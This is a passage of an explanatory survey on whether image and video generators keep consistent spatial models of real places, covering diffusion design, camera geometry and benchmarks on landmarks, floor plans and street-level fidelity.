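# Whether image and video generators hold consistent spatial models of real places

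## What it means for a generator to hold a spatial model of a place

Image and video generators turn a written description, a photograph or both into new pictures and clips. Current ones render real cities well enough that a generated view of the Chicago riverfront can pass for a snapshot. Someone who knows Chicago also knows which tower stands behind which, and can guess what will come into view two blocks further on. A generator has something similar if it holds a spatial model of the city, meaning information about where things are relative to each other that stays the same when the viewpoint changes.

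The question matters most for video, because researchers increasingly discuss video generators as possible world models, systems that predict how an environment will respond to an action so that a robot or software agent can rehearse before it acts. If buildings changed places when the agent walked round the block, the simulator would prepare it poorly for the real street. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a world model back through control engineering to psychology, where it meant a small-scale copy of reality in the head.

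### How an image generator works

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many steps until a picture remains. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the three-part design that Stable Diffusion and many later systems follow. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. An autoencoder, a pair of networks, shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers (the latent image) and expands such a grid back into an image. A denoiser generates new images by removing noise from the small grid.

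The compression is meant to save computation. Most of the bits in a digital image record detail that people barely notice, and Rombach and colleagues note that the strongest earlier diffusion models, which worked on every pixel, often took hundreds of GPU-days to train. A current example of compression is Qwen-Image-2.0, from Alibaba's Qwen team. According to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), its autoencoder shrinks each side of the image sixteenfold and stores 64 numbers for each cell of the resulting grid. A 1024 × 1024 pixel image becomes 64 × 64 cells, with about a twelfth as many numbers as the original.

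To train the denoiser, engineers take a photograph with its caption, compress the photograph, mix in a random amount of noise and have the network guess what the noise was. In the notation of Rombach and colleagues, training makes this quantity as small as possible, on average over all photographs and noise levels:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here ε is the noise added to the image, z_t is the noisy latent image at noise level t, τ(y) is the encoded caption, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. Many newer models instead predict the direction from the noise to the clean image, a variant called flow matching, but the training task is similar. To generate an image, the program gives the denoiser pure noise and a prompt, and the denoiser removes the noise a little at a time. Qwen-Image-2.0 does this in 40 steps, and a faster version does it in four. The prompt affects the image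 through attention, in which each patch of the image draws on other patches, or on the words of the prompt, in proportion to their learned relevance.

That formula has no term for a camera or for distance. The latent image is a flat grid whose cells correspond to regions of the picture. A rival design predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words, and its pieces are also parts of the picture rather than locations in the scene. A denoising network learned anything it knows about the surroundings of the Eiffel Tower because that helped it remove noise from photographs.

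Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, ask whether a diffusion model memorizes superficial links between pixels and words or learns an underlying model of objects and how they are usually arranged. The question is open, and there are decent reasons to expect either answer. Depth affects how large things look, what covers what and which parts are blurred, so a network that works out depth should better predict the noise added to training images, even if it isn't trained to estimate depth. But tourists photograph a famous building from a handful of spots, and a network that can reproduce the views from those spots will score well without knowing how the views fit together.

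### From one picture to a clip

A video generator works the same way on a stack of frames. *Wan* (2025), the report on Alibaba's open video generator, gives typical figures. The model's autoencoder shrinks a clip eightfold in height and width and fourfold in time. A five-second clip of 81 frames at 1280 × 720 pixels becomes 21 latent frames, which the denoiser cuts into 75,600 patches and cleans all together in about 50 steps. Every patch can draw on every other patch in any frame, as *Count Once, Carry Through* (2026) describes for this family of models. This can make a tower in the last frame match the tower in the first. The network may well learn to use these connections for geometry, but its designers have not built any geometry in. Each patch is labelled with its row, column and frame, but not with a position on the ground.

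Most video diffusion models still denoise a fixed-length clip all at once, according to *ViRDM* (2026). This doesn't work for a scene that has to respond to a user's moves, because the end of the clip is generated along with the beginning. Video world models, which continue a scene in response to camera moves or a user's actions, therefore tend to work in chunks. *ReelCache* (2026) describes two nested loops, in which the denoiser processes one short chunk over several steps, then moves on to the next with the preceding chunks as context. The context can't grow indefinitely. *ReelCache* illustrates a rolling window of three chunks, and *Custom Forcing* (2026) describes a common arrangement that keeps the first few frames permanently, along with a window of recent frames, and discards everything in between. If a tower left the picture a minute ago, the model may have no frame in memory that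 shows it, and would then have to generate something plausible when the camera turns back.

Control engineers describe a system by its state, a compact set of variables, and update it by a rule, S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t), where the old state and an action determine the new state. Wang and colleagues call most video generators stateless because only the past frames serve as a state. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SceneAE*, make a related complaint about latent grids, which describe how a scene looks from particular viewpoints. If a wall appears in ten overlapping views, the grid encodes it ten times, and the network has to learn to make the ten versions agree. Their system stores a scene as 3,000 points, each with a 3D position and a description of what is there, and projects the points into any camera view the user chooses. Other systems keep a cloud of 3D points as a memory beside the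 generator. These are all additions to the standard design, which contains no map, list of buildings or 3D scene.

Choices about training data probably make it harder for a generator to learn a spatial model of a place. To get livelier motion, *Wan* sorts its footage by motion quality and drops crowded street scenes. It also samples clips in which mainly the camera moves, such as aerial shots, much less often because they resemble still images. But footage from a camera moving past buildings shows which ones are nearer. *Wan* also trains its captioning model to recognize thousands of celebrities, film characters and landmarks, so that a caption can name the building in a shot. This links the name to the building's appearance, but the name carries no information about what stands 200 metres to the east.

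### Cameras, depth and two towers

The geometry of a camera is simple enough that one can check a generator with a pocket calculator. Treat the camera as a box with a pinhole, and let f be the focal length, the distance from the pinhole to the image. A point that lies X metres to the right of the camera and Z metres ahead of it lands on the image at

x = f X / Z

to the right of the centre. The same rule with height in place of X gives the vertical position. An MIT textbook chapter, *Pinhole Image Formation and linear perspective*, derives this from two similar triangles, one in the scene and one inside the camera. The division by Z is the reason why distant things look small: double the depth, and the size on the image halves.

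X and Z are distances measured from the camera, so they change when the camera moves. The camera pose is its position and direction, three numbers for each. Hata and Savarese, in *CS231A Course Notes 1*, write the pose as a rotation and a shift that convert every point from world coordinates to camera coordinates, where the pinhole rule applies. A single photograph records x but not Z, so a small tower close by and a large one far off can cover the same pixels. Film crews use this effect to make adult actors look like hobbits. People and depth-estimation programs estimate Z from cues such as familiar sizes and overlap. The programs produce a depth map, which gives the distance from the camera to the surface seen at each pixel.

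Suppose a camera faces north. Tower A stands 100 m north of it. Tower B stands 300 m north and 50 m east. The angle to a tower is the one whose tangent is X/Z, so A is at 0 degrees and B, with 50/300, is at 9.5 degrees to the right. Now carry the camera 50 m west, still facing north. Both towers are 50 m further to the right than before. A has X = 50 and Z = 100, which puts it at 26.6 degrees. B has X = 100 and Z = 300, which puts it at 18.4. The towers have swapped places. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels the positions on the image are these:

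| Camera position | Tower A | Tower B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0° (0 px) | 9.5° (167 px) |
| 25 m west | 14.0° (250 px) | 14.0° (250 px) |
| 50 m west | 26.6° (500 px) | 18.4° (333 px) |

Halfway along the walk, tower A is directly in front of tower B. Over the whole walk, A moves 500 pixels across the image and B moves 167, because B is three times as far away.

Anyone with the first photograph and its depth map could have computed the last row without taking a second photograph. Tower B appears at pixel 167 with a depth of 300 m, so it lies 167 × 300 / 1,000 = 50 m to the right. Seen from 50 m further west, it lies 100 m to the right, and the pinhole rule puts it at pixel 333. This calculation, called reprojection, finds where points seen from one camera pose should appear from another. The distance in pixels between the computed position and the drawn one measures the error. The accuracy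 of reprojection depends on the depths used. If B were given a depth of 100 m, the same as A, the same arithmetic would put it at pixel 667, still to the right of A.

A generator that has learned only the usual photograph makes that mistake. It may repeat the photograph unchanged or slide it sideways as a flat image, and B stays on the right either way. The error shows only if the camera changes position. When a camera turns on the spot, all angles change by the same amount. If it turns 20 degrees to the left, A is at 20 degrees and B at 29.5, in the same order as before. According to the MIT chapter, a single warp of the flat image relates two such views, with no need for depth. A generated clip that only pans across a skyline is therefore weak evidence of a spatial model, and one in which the camera moves sideways past the skyline is much better evidence.

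### Four things a generator could have

Saying that a generator "knows" a place could mean any of four things: its images look like the place, the geometry within a single view is correct, the scene stays the same across views, or the layout matches that of the real place. A generator can meet any of the first three conditions without meeting the next.

A building's look consists of its materials, colours and style. A generator may give tower A the right stone and windows but draw its edges in a way no camera could have captured. Lines that are parallel in the world either stay parallel in a photograph or, when extended, meet at a single point. If the window ledges on one wall run towards three different points, the generator has reproduced the tower's look but not its geometry.

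Correct geometry in each view does not guarantee that the views show the same scene. Imagine a generated clip of the walk west. After 25 m it correctly shows the towers in line, but after 50 m it has returned to the familiar order, with A at pixel 500 and B at 667. Each frame would pass as a photograph. Yet B moved 83 pixels over the first 25 m, which fits a tower 300 m away, and 417 pixels over the next 25 m, which fits a tower 60 m away. One tower cannot be in both places, so the clip lacks 3D consistency, the agreement of several views with one possible three-dimensional scene, real or invented. *VideoCoS* (2026) formalises the underlying idea by treating every frame as a two-dimensional observation of a scene in which objects keep their identity and shape while the camera moves. Smooth motion does not guarantee 3D consistency, since a street can change shape slowly enough that no two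 neighbouring frames look wrong. *GAE* (2026) reports that frames can be photorealistic while the geometry that software recovers from them drifts. A related property, revisit consistency, means that a generated place stays the same when the camera leaves it and comes back.

A generated scene can also be internally consistent but fail to match the real place. Suppose a copy one third the size replaces tower B, 100 m north and 16.7 m east of the camera, with trees hiding its base. From the starting point, the view is pixel-for-pixel identical to the real one. A generator could render an hour-long walk through this scene without any inconsistency, but from 50 m to the west it would show B at 33.7 degrees, while the real tower is at 18.4. The scene lacks geographic fidelity, the agreement between a generated view and the real place it is meant to show. This is also why a perfect match with a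 well-known photograph is weak evidence about layout. Distinguishing the real arrangement from the miniature requires generating a view that few people have photographed and comparing it with a map or a picture from that spot.

The order of the four is for convenience. A city planner's model made of grey boxes, for example, has the true layout but almost none of the look. Generators pick up the look most easily because they learn from photographs, but they have a spatial model, as defined here, only if one scene persists. A spatial model of Chicago, rather than of a place that resembles it, also needs the true layout.

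Researchers can also look for a spatial model inside the network, in its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes an input. A probe is a small model trained to read a property, such as depth, from those numbers. Chen and colleagues used the simplest kind, a weighted sum, on Stable Diffusion, which had learned from images without any depth data. A large network computes so many numbers that a probe may find a pattern by luck, so they ran the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights and used its score as the baseline. A good score shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. An intervention tests for use: the researcher changes the activations and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Chen and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe placed the main object about 100 pixels from its original position, then continued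 the denoising with the same prompt and starting noise. The probes could read depth, and the images tended to follow the change. These results cover only geometry within a single view. To find a persistent scene, a probe would have to read the same position for tower B from two frames taken 50 m apart.

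## Landmarks: the right building in the right position

Landmarks are a convenient first test of geographic accuracy because anyone can look up what a famous building looks like and where it stands. A generator asked for a city may draw a building with the wrong towers, draw the same building every time, or put correctly drawn buildings in the wrong places. Researchers have measured how buildings look far more often than where they are placed.

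### The building itself

*KITTEN* (2024), a benchmark from Google DeepMind and the University of California, Merced, built 6,440 prompts from 322 Wikipedia entities in eight domains, including landmarks. Some prompts were for a plain photo, while others were for the entity in a new setting, next to another object, in a painting style or in an odd material, such as a palace made of crystal. Five raters compared each image with real photographs and scored its faithfulness from 1 (no similarity) to 5 (completely faithful). They also judged whether the image followed the rest of the prompt.

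| Generator | Landmarks | Vehicles | All eight domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 1.95 | 3.57 | 2.51 |
| Flux | 1.77 | 3.89 | 2.74 |
| Imagen | 2.11 | 3.62 | 2.82 |
| Imagen 3 | 2.31 | 4.04 | 3.17 |
| DreamBooth (Stable Diffusion retrained on photos of the entity) | 3.06 | 3.88 | 3.08 |
| Instruct-Imagen (Imagen with photos of the entity as input) | 4.06 | 4.70 | 4.22 |

Imagen 3, the best of the generators that worked from text alone, drew cars well and landmarks poorly. Flux beat its predecessor, Stable Diffusion, overall but did worse on landmarks. Differences between closely ranked models are uncertain, though, because the percentages that *KITTEN* publishes for each domain are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each landmark score is based on only about 32 images.

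Instruct-Imagen, in the last row, receives real photographs of the building while it generates, and its landmark score is almost double that of Imagen, the model it builds on. Imagen's problem was therefore mostly missing information about these particular buildings, since a version of it could draw them when given pictures. But the share of landmark images that followed the rest of the prompt fell from 59% to 50%, and across all domains it fell from 72% to 47%. *KITTEN* attributes the drop to over-reliance on the reference photos, which made it harder for the model to show the entity in new arrangements.

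A second benchmark, *T2I-FactualBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2024), reached similar results with a different judge. It covers 1,600 concepts, including 357 locations such as the Leaning Tower of Pisa, Mont Saint-Michel and the windmills of Kinderdijk. The language model GPT-4o compared each generated image with a reference photo and awarded one point each for matching shape, colour, texture and distinctive details. When the prompt was just "An image of" and the name, Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 46% and DALL·E 3, the best of seven generators, scored 56%, though its score excludes real people. Reference photos helped here too. A version of Stable Diffusion XL that takes pictures as input scored 85%, against 46% for the original.

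Locations and plants were the weakest domains. Huang and colleagues found that the generators failed on fine parts of landmark buildings, such as statues and architectural decoration. In other domains, the typical errors were overly smooth surfaces, similar but wrong objects (a wild boar in place of a tapir), and mixed features when a prompt named two things. GPT-4o's scores agreed only moderately with human scores (rank correlation 0.57). *KITTEN* reports a correlation of 0.51 between its own raters' scores and a feature similarity score from the vision model DINO. Automatic scores of this kind can separate good landmark images from bad ones on average, but they are rough for any single image.

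Neither benchmark tests where a building stands. *KITTEN* even rewards moving it. Nearly a third of its prompts put the entity in a specified setting, such as Bandinelli Palace against snowy mountains, and a generator that showed the palace on its real street instead would lose marks. Scores on both benchmarks therefore reflect how a building looks and hardly measure the layout of a place.

Both also tested generators that are now at least two years old. A somewhat later study, *Architecture inside the mirage* (Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues, 2026), evaluated 600 images generated in January 2025 with Adobe Firefly, DALL·E 3, Imagen 3, Midjourney and Microsoft Image Generator. Its 30 prompts named styles, building types and elements, such as High Gothic or a Doric capital, but no individual buildings. Two architectural historians, rather than amateurs, marked each image as accurate or not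 based on proportion, ornament, structure and historical authenticity. Imagen 3 had the highest share of accurate images, at 52%, and Microsoft's generator had the lowest, at 32%. The average was 42%, and the differences in overall accuracy between systems were not statistically significant.

Their case study of column capitals, the carved blocks at the top of columns, shows more clearly what goes wrong. A Doric capital is plain, an Ionic one has scrolls, and a Corinthian one is covered in carved leaves. The generators got 95% of the Corinthian capitals right but only 5% of the Doric and Ionic ones, and the inaccurate Doric capitals often had Corinthian leaves. Magrill and colleagues found that the generators also tended to add extra ornament to whole buildings. The generators produced convincing Byzantine decoration but struggled to arrange a building's volumes as a Byzantine plan requires.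 For the International Style, several drew what looked like Le Corbusier's two-storey Villa Savoye with additional floors. These errors are consistent with the generators having learned surfaces better than the shapes underneath, but the historians didn't score the two separately.

### Which landmarks appear at all

A generator may draw a cathedral well but encode little else about the city around it. Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026), in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, gave OpenAI's image generators the prompt "Generate an image of Vienna" 30 times each and noted which landmark stood in the foreground. They also tested having GPT-4o rewrite the prompt before a generator draws the image, as happens for many users.

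St. Stephen's Cathedral dominated the images from every system. GPT Image 1 put it in the foreground of 29 of its 30 images and drew the Karlskirche, a baroque church, in the other. No image from any system featured the Musikverein, home of the New Year's Concert.

To compare the systems, Liu and colleagues borrowed a measure that ecologists use for the number of species in a forest, the Hill number:

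D = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

Here p_i is the share of images that feature landmark i, and q sets how much weight common landmarks get. With q = 0 the formula counts landmarks. With q = 2 it is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, which gives the number of equally common landmarks that would be just as varied. Four landmarks with a quarter of the images each score 4. GPT Image 1's images of Vienna, with shares of 29/30 and 1/30, score 1.07, or effectively one landmark.

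A refinement of the score counts similar landmarks as partly the same. Liu and colleagues measured similarity by the number of steps between two buildings in Wikidata, a public database that sorts things into classes. St. Stephen's and the Karlskirche are three steps apart, which gives a similarity of 1/(1+3) = 0.25, while the cathedral and the State Opera are four steps apart, which gives 0.20. If a generator drew the two churches equally often, the refined score at q = 2 would be 1.6 rather than 2. The steps don't measure physical distance. Two churches at opposite ends of a city count as more similar than a church and an opera house on the same square, so the score measures variety but not layout.

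The last column below applies the simple formula with q = 2 to the published percentages, leaving out images without a recognizable landmark.

| Generator, oldest first | Images with a recognizable landmark | St. Stephen's in the foreground, share of all images | Equivalent number of landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 67% | 47% | 1.9 |
| DALL·E 3 | 90% | 73% | 1.5 |
| GPT Image 1 | 100% | 97% | 1.1 |
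| GPT Image 1 Mini | 100% | 63% | 2.1 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 100% | 60% | 2.4 |

Newer models were better at drawing identifiable landmarks, but the diversity of their images fell from DALL·E 2 to GPT Image 1, then rose with the two later models. Liu and colleagues rank DALL·E 2, the oldest model, as the most diverse on the simple measure once q exceeds about 1. That ranking seems to depend on its ten failed images, because without them its score drops below that of GPT Image 1.5. With 30 images per model, small gaps in the last column could be due to chance, but the gap between GPT Image 1 and the rest is too large for that.

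Liu and colleagues point out that people would also think of the cathedral first, so its dominance is not an error in itself. But it gives users a narrow picture of the city. It also limits what researchers can learn about a generator's spatial model from open prompts, because 29 pictures of one cathedral contain few pairs of landmarks whose positions they could check.

### Landmarks in relation to each other

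One of the Vienna images shows two landmarks that nobody standing at its viewpoint could see together. GPT-4o had rewritten the prompt to include both St. Stephen's Cathedral and the State Opera, and the generator drew the cathedral in front and the opera house behind it. This is a single example, and Liu and colleagues did not count how often this happened. GPT-4o supplied a list of sights without specifying their arrangement, and the generator fitted them all into one frame. With a spatial model of Vienna, it would have had to leave one of them out.

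*CityRAG* (Chou, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested video generation from a photograph taken on Westminster Bridge in London, turning the camera left towards Big Ben and the Houses of Parliament. Its own system, which receives Street View images of the location while it generates, showed both landmarks. A 2025 version of Veo, Google's general video generator, invented a different view.

Turning the camera on the spot reveals little about depth, but it tests layout well once the view passes the edge of the starting photograph, because the generator then has to supply what really stands there. Veo may have failed to recognize the bridge from one picture, or it may have recognized the bridge without knowing what lies to the left of that view. The example does not show which happened. If Veo did not recognize the bridge, naming it in the prompt might have helped. *CityRAG* presents the comparison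 to illustrate its own system's strength, so it shows that this failure occurs but not how often.

*Generating 3D-Consistent Videos from Unposed Internet Photos* (Chou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same first author, set a task that depends less on memory. It gave video generators a handful of photos of one site, of the kind tourists post online, without their camera poses. The generators had to produce a video that moves from one photo to the next, as if someone had walked between the spots where the photos were taken.

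The two towers from the previous section show why this is hard. If the two photos come from the start and the end of the walk, a generator must work out that the camera moved west, that B is further away, and that A passes in front of B halfway. Fading one picture into the other would show four half-transparent towers. FILM, a program built to fill in frames between similar pictures, produced blurry transitions when the photos were far apart. Chou and colleagues report that existing video generators, such as the commercial Luma Dream Machine, failed at the task.

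The researchers' own model, KFC-W, learned from two kinds of data without any camera measurements. Ordinary videos taught it how a view changes smoothly, and collections of internet photos taught it how one site looks from widely separated positions and in different light. In user studies, viewers preferred its videos to those of existing generators, and the team could build 3D reconstructions from them. So a video generator can learn how views of a site relate from 2D images alone, and the commercial model's failure in 2024 did not reflect a limit of video generation itself. However, the input photographs already show what the site looks like, so the generator only has to find the arrangement that connects them. Success shows that it can work out the geometry between views, but does not require prior knowledge of the real place.

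### Floor plans: layout without fame

Apartments make useful tests because nobody has photographed them thousands of times. In *Blueprint-Bench* (2025), Petersson, Backlund and colleagues at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, gave models about 20 interior photographs of each of 50 apartments and asked for a floor plan. The plan had to use black walls, green doors and one red dot per room so that a program could read it.

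The program numbers the rooms by size, largest first, and records which rooms share a door. It then compares this network with that of the true plan. Half of the score is the number of connections found in both networks divided by the number found in either. Smaller parts of the score compare the number of doors each room has, how densely the rooms connect, the total numbers of rooms and doors, and the directions the doors face. The score does not include the shape of the rooms.

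Petersson and colleagues used typical floor plans that models had drawn without seeing any photographs as a baseline. In September 2025, most models scored no better than this baseline. The exceptions were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, which wrote code to draw their plans. Of the two image generators, GPT Image followed the drawing rules but scored about the same as the baseline. Nano Banana, Google's image generator, scored far below it, mostly because it kept adding furniture and windows that the rules forbade. Its low score is therefore poor evidence about its grasp of the rooms. GPT Image's score is more informative because its plans were readable.

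Humans tried 12 of the apartments. Their plans always connected the rooms correctly, but they sometimes misjudged which room was larger, which can lower the score sharply. Suppose a five-room apartment has a hall, the fourth-largest room, that opens onto all the others. A person draws every door in the right place but makes the hall slightly larger than the kitchen, which was third. Rooms are numbered by size, so the hall becomes room 3 and the kitchen room 4. The true connections are 1–4, 2–4, 3–4 and 4–5, and the drawn ones are 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 and 3–5. Only one of the seven distinct connections appears in both lists, so the plan gets 0.14 on the part that makes up half of the score.

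AI systems have improved a great deal since then. The second version of the test uses a scale where 0 is blind guessing and 1 is a perfect plan. On Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ties with humans at 0.586, and Gemini 4 Argon scores 0.544. As the example of the hall suggests, a person who understood the apartment might seem to deserve a much higher score than 0.586. Equal scores can also result from different mistakes. According to Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* page, the human figure comes from a subset of the apartments. The page also says that the scoring ignores rotation and reflection, so a mirror-image plan would get full marks even though a visitor relying on it would turn left for a kitchen on the right.

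The second version tests only agents, which can look at the photos repeatedly, keep notes and revise their drawings. It includes no image generator that draws the plan in one go. The result for Gemini 4 shows that a current model can work out much of a layout from a set of ordinary photographs. The leaderboard doesn't measure whether a generator does anything similar when it produces a view of the same apartment.

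### How far fame explains the pattern

How well generators draw a building seems to vary largely with its fame. Magrill and colleagues sorted their prompts into common, intermediate and rare terms, and the common ones produced 2.7 times as many accurate images as the rare ones. All four images were accurate in 41% of the sets from common prompts, compared with 4% of those from rare prompts.

*T2I-FactualBench* provides unplanned evidence on the same point. Its harder levels ask for a concept in a particular state, or for several concepts at once, yet Stable Diffusion 3.5's score for the concepts themselves rose from 46% to 65% and then 69%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o, which wrote the harder prompts, discarded concepts it couldn't combine sensibly and favoured well-known ones. When they replaced specific concepts in 100 of the hardest prompts with general ones, such as "Basset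 hound dog" with "dog", the score rose from 65% to 85%.

However, none of these studies counted how many photographs of each building the generators were trained on. Magrill and colleagues judged rarity by how prevalent a term is in architectural history. Huang and colleagues hypothesized that thin coverage in common training sets explains the weak results on locations. A direct test would compare each building's score with the number of its pictures in the training data, which the companies that make the commercial generators do not publish. Fame also does not fully explain how well generators reproduce a building's look. They almost always got Doric capitals wrong, although these are among the best-known forms in Western architecture.

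Fame explains even less about whether a generator puts a building in the right position. Big Ben is one of the most photographed buildings in the world, but Veo did not put it beside the bridge. Vienna's cathedral and opera house are both famous, but the generator drew them in a view that does not exist. A plausible reason is that even a large number of pictures of a building may not show where it stands relative to others. A generator can learn what towers A and B look like from a million close-ups of each, but not that they are 9.5 degrees apart. Only photographs that show both towers, or the ground between them, contain that information.

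If this is right, generators should place landmarks correctly when people usually photograph them together, as they do Big Ben and the Houses of Parliament, and misplace equally famous landmarks that rarely appear in the same photograph. The Westminster example is already a little evidence against the idea, unless Veo failed to recognize the bridge. Settling the question would require testing a few hundred pairs of landmarks and counting the photographs that show each pair together.

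## Streets, neighbourhoods and coordinates

Ordinary streets are a harder test than landmarks because few people photograph them for their own sake. Prompts can also specify them in steps, giving first only the city, then the neighbourhood and street, then the latitude and longitude. If a generator's knowledge of places worked like a map, each step should bring the picture closer to the real spot.

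### A test on 112 street blocks

Tan (2026), in *GeoFidelity-Bench*, tested this on six open-weight generators, which anyone can download and run. The test covers 112 stretches of named street, each 500 m to 2 km long, which Tan calls blocks. They are spread over 25 cities on six continents, from ten in Tokyo to one each in Berlin, Melbourne and Nairobi. Each block comes with at least 25 real daytime photos from Mapillary, a public collection of pictures that volunteers take with phones, dashcams and bicycle cameras.

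Each generator produced four images per block at three prompt levels. The shortest prompt gave the city and country, the next added the street and neighbourhood, and the longest also gave the coordinates of the block's midpoint in digits.

Tan scored the images in two ways. Both use DINOv2, a vision model that turns an image into a list of numbers so that similar-looking scenes get similar lists. For the similarity score, a program averages the lists of the four generated images into one list, g, and those of the real photos into another, r. It then computes

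similarity = (g · r) / (‖g‖ ‖r‖)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The retrieval score works like a multiple-choice question. The program compares each generated image with the real photos of up to five blocks: the right one, two others in the same city, one in another city where people drive on the same side of the road, and one in a random other city. The image counts as correct if the right block is the closest match.

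| Generator | Similarity, city only | Similarity, street and neighbourhood added | Similarity, GPS also added | Right block picked (street and neighbourhood in prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.512 | 0.536 | 0.536 | 40.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.432 | 0.515 | 0.516 | 37.5% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.465 | 0.499 | 0.507 | 38.2% |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.459 | 0.486 | 0.489 | 42.2% |
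| FLUX.1-dev | 0.456 | 0.484 | 0.496 | 38.8% |
| HunyuanDiT | 0.458 | 0.477 | 0.478 | 42.0% |

Adding the street and neighbourhood raised similarity by 0.036 on average, and similarity rose for every generator and in 21 of the 25 cities. Adding coordinates raised it by a further 0.004 and improved it in only 14 cities.

On average, generated images were matched to their own block 39.9% of the time, compared with 85.5% for real photos of the block that Tan had set aside. The generators' score is about twice the 20% expected from a blind guess among five, but only slightly above the 36% or so that a generator would score on Tan's list of blocks if it always captured the look of the right city and nothing about its streets. Its images would then be matched at random among the three candidates from that city, or fewer where the benchmark has only one or two blocks. Adding the names raised retrieval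 by four to five percentage points, so prompts with just the city must have scored about 35%, close to what such a generator would score.

Similarity scores for individual images lead to the same conclusion. Generated images had an average similarity of 0.451 to their target block and 0.449 to another block in the same city, compared with 0.734 and 0.557 for real photos. Both kinds of image were far less similar to blocks in other cities (0.14 to 0.20), so the generators do capture something of each city. Tan's examples from city-only prompts have plausible tropical plants, European street widths and dense Tokyo signs, but they often get the kerbs, lane markings, shopfronts and placement of poles wrong, and these details distinguish one street from the next.

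### What the street name contributes

Naming any street might help, even the wrong one. Tan tested this by swapping in names from other blocks in the benchmark, from the same city where possible, and scoring the images against the original block.

| Names in the prompt | Similarity to the real block | Right block picked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct street and neighbourhood | 0.499 | 39.9% |
| Wrong street | 0.498 | 37.3% |
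| Wrong neighbourhood | 0.492 | 36.1% |
| Both wrong | 0.488 | 34.4% |

Similarity hardly changed when the prompt named the wrong street. With both names wrong, it was still 0.024 above the city-only level, so about two thirds of the gain from adding names came from naming any street and neighbourhood. The wrong names may have reinforced the look of the city or made the picture more like a street scene. The remaining third depended on the right names, as did the gain of about five percentage points in retrieval. The effect of the right names is real but small, and the neighbourhood seems to matter somewhat more than the street.

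In one of Tan's comparisons, real photos of other streets in the same country reached a similarity of 0.710 to the target block, well above the best generator's 0.536, but they picked out the target only 25.9% of the time, less often than any generator. This is probably because much of what DINOv2 captures is not specific to the street. Two dashcam photos from Tokyo, for example, share the height of the camera, the amount of road in the frame, the light and the parked cars. These features make the photos more similar to each other, and generated images may lack them. They don't help in the retrieval test, because the wrong candidates from the same city share them too. The real photos are also at a disadvantage in that test because some of them show one of the wrong answers. They usually come from the target's own city, since only the United States and Australia have more than one city in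 the benchmark.

Retrieval is therefore the better guide to what a generator encodes about a street. The two scores rank the generators differently. HunyuanDiT has the lowest similarity but nearly the highest retrieval. The CLIP score, a popular measure of how well an image matches its prompt, is almost no help in judging whether the image matches the street. Tan found that no image retrieved the right block in 46.4% of the image sets with the top quarter of CLIP scores, compared with 47.3% of all sets.

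Neither score measures layout directly. The program averages photos of a block taken from many positions, so a generated street with the right shopfronts in the wrong order could score almost as well as the real sequence. A high score would therefore not show whether the generator had a spatial model of the street. The low scores are more informative, because a generator that cannot reproduce what distinguishes a street from its neighbours is unlikely to have the street's buildings in the right order.

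### Commercial generators

All six generators Tan tested date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a closed commercial model. No street-level test of this kind appears to exist for closed models. *GeoDiv* (2026), a framework for measuring geographical diversity, covers 16 countries with 160,000 images, but these also come from open-weight models.

The evidence on closed models is coarser. Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's generators on the landmarks of a single city, Vienna. *Can Cities Have Personalities?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study that compared DALL·E 2's pictures of 64 cities with outside reference material and found recognizable urban identities. Tan's open models also did well at roughly that level.

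An informal trial comes closer to a test of layout. In Malagis' *Exploring Nano Banana's Novel Applications in the GIS Field*, the user draws a red arrow on a map and asks Google's Nano Banana to draw the view from that point in that direction. To do this properly, the generator has to work out which buildings lie ahead of the arrow. The results for Shanghai were good, but those for Wuhan were mostly composites, and Malagis suspects a lack of street-level photos of Wuhan. The trial is a blog post with a few examples and no scoring. Newer models also make the test harder to interpret. Raisinghani's *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model* presents a successor that can use Google Search, so a correct street may come from a lookup rather than from what the network has stored.

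*Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026), based on tests for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, found that closed language models have become much better at the reverse task of naming the place in a photo. But recognizing a street is easier than drawing it, because a single shop sign or road marking may be enough to identify the place.

### States, capitals and a bare "USA"

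Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2026), in *AI's Blind Spots*, examined how the knowledge of two of the same generators, FLUX.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, is distributed across the United States. Each prompt asked for a photorealistic street-view photo of one of the 50 states, one of the 50 state capitals, or just "USA". Each model generated 150 images for each of the 101 prompts.

To compare two places, Beneduce and colleagues treated the DINOv2 lists of their images as two clouds of points and computed the distance between the clouds:

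d = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

Here μ is the average list for a place and Σ describes how its images vary around that average. The first term compares the averages, and the second compares the variation. Two places with the same average and the same variation have a distance of zero.

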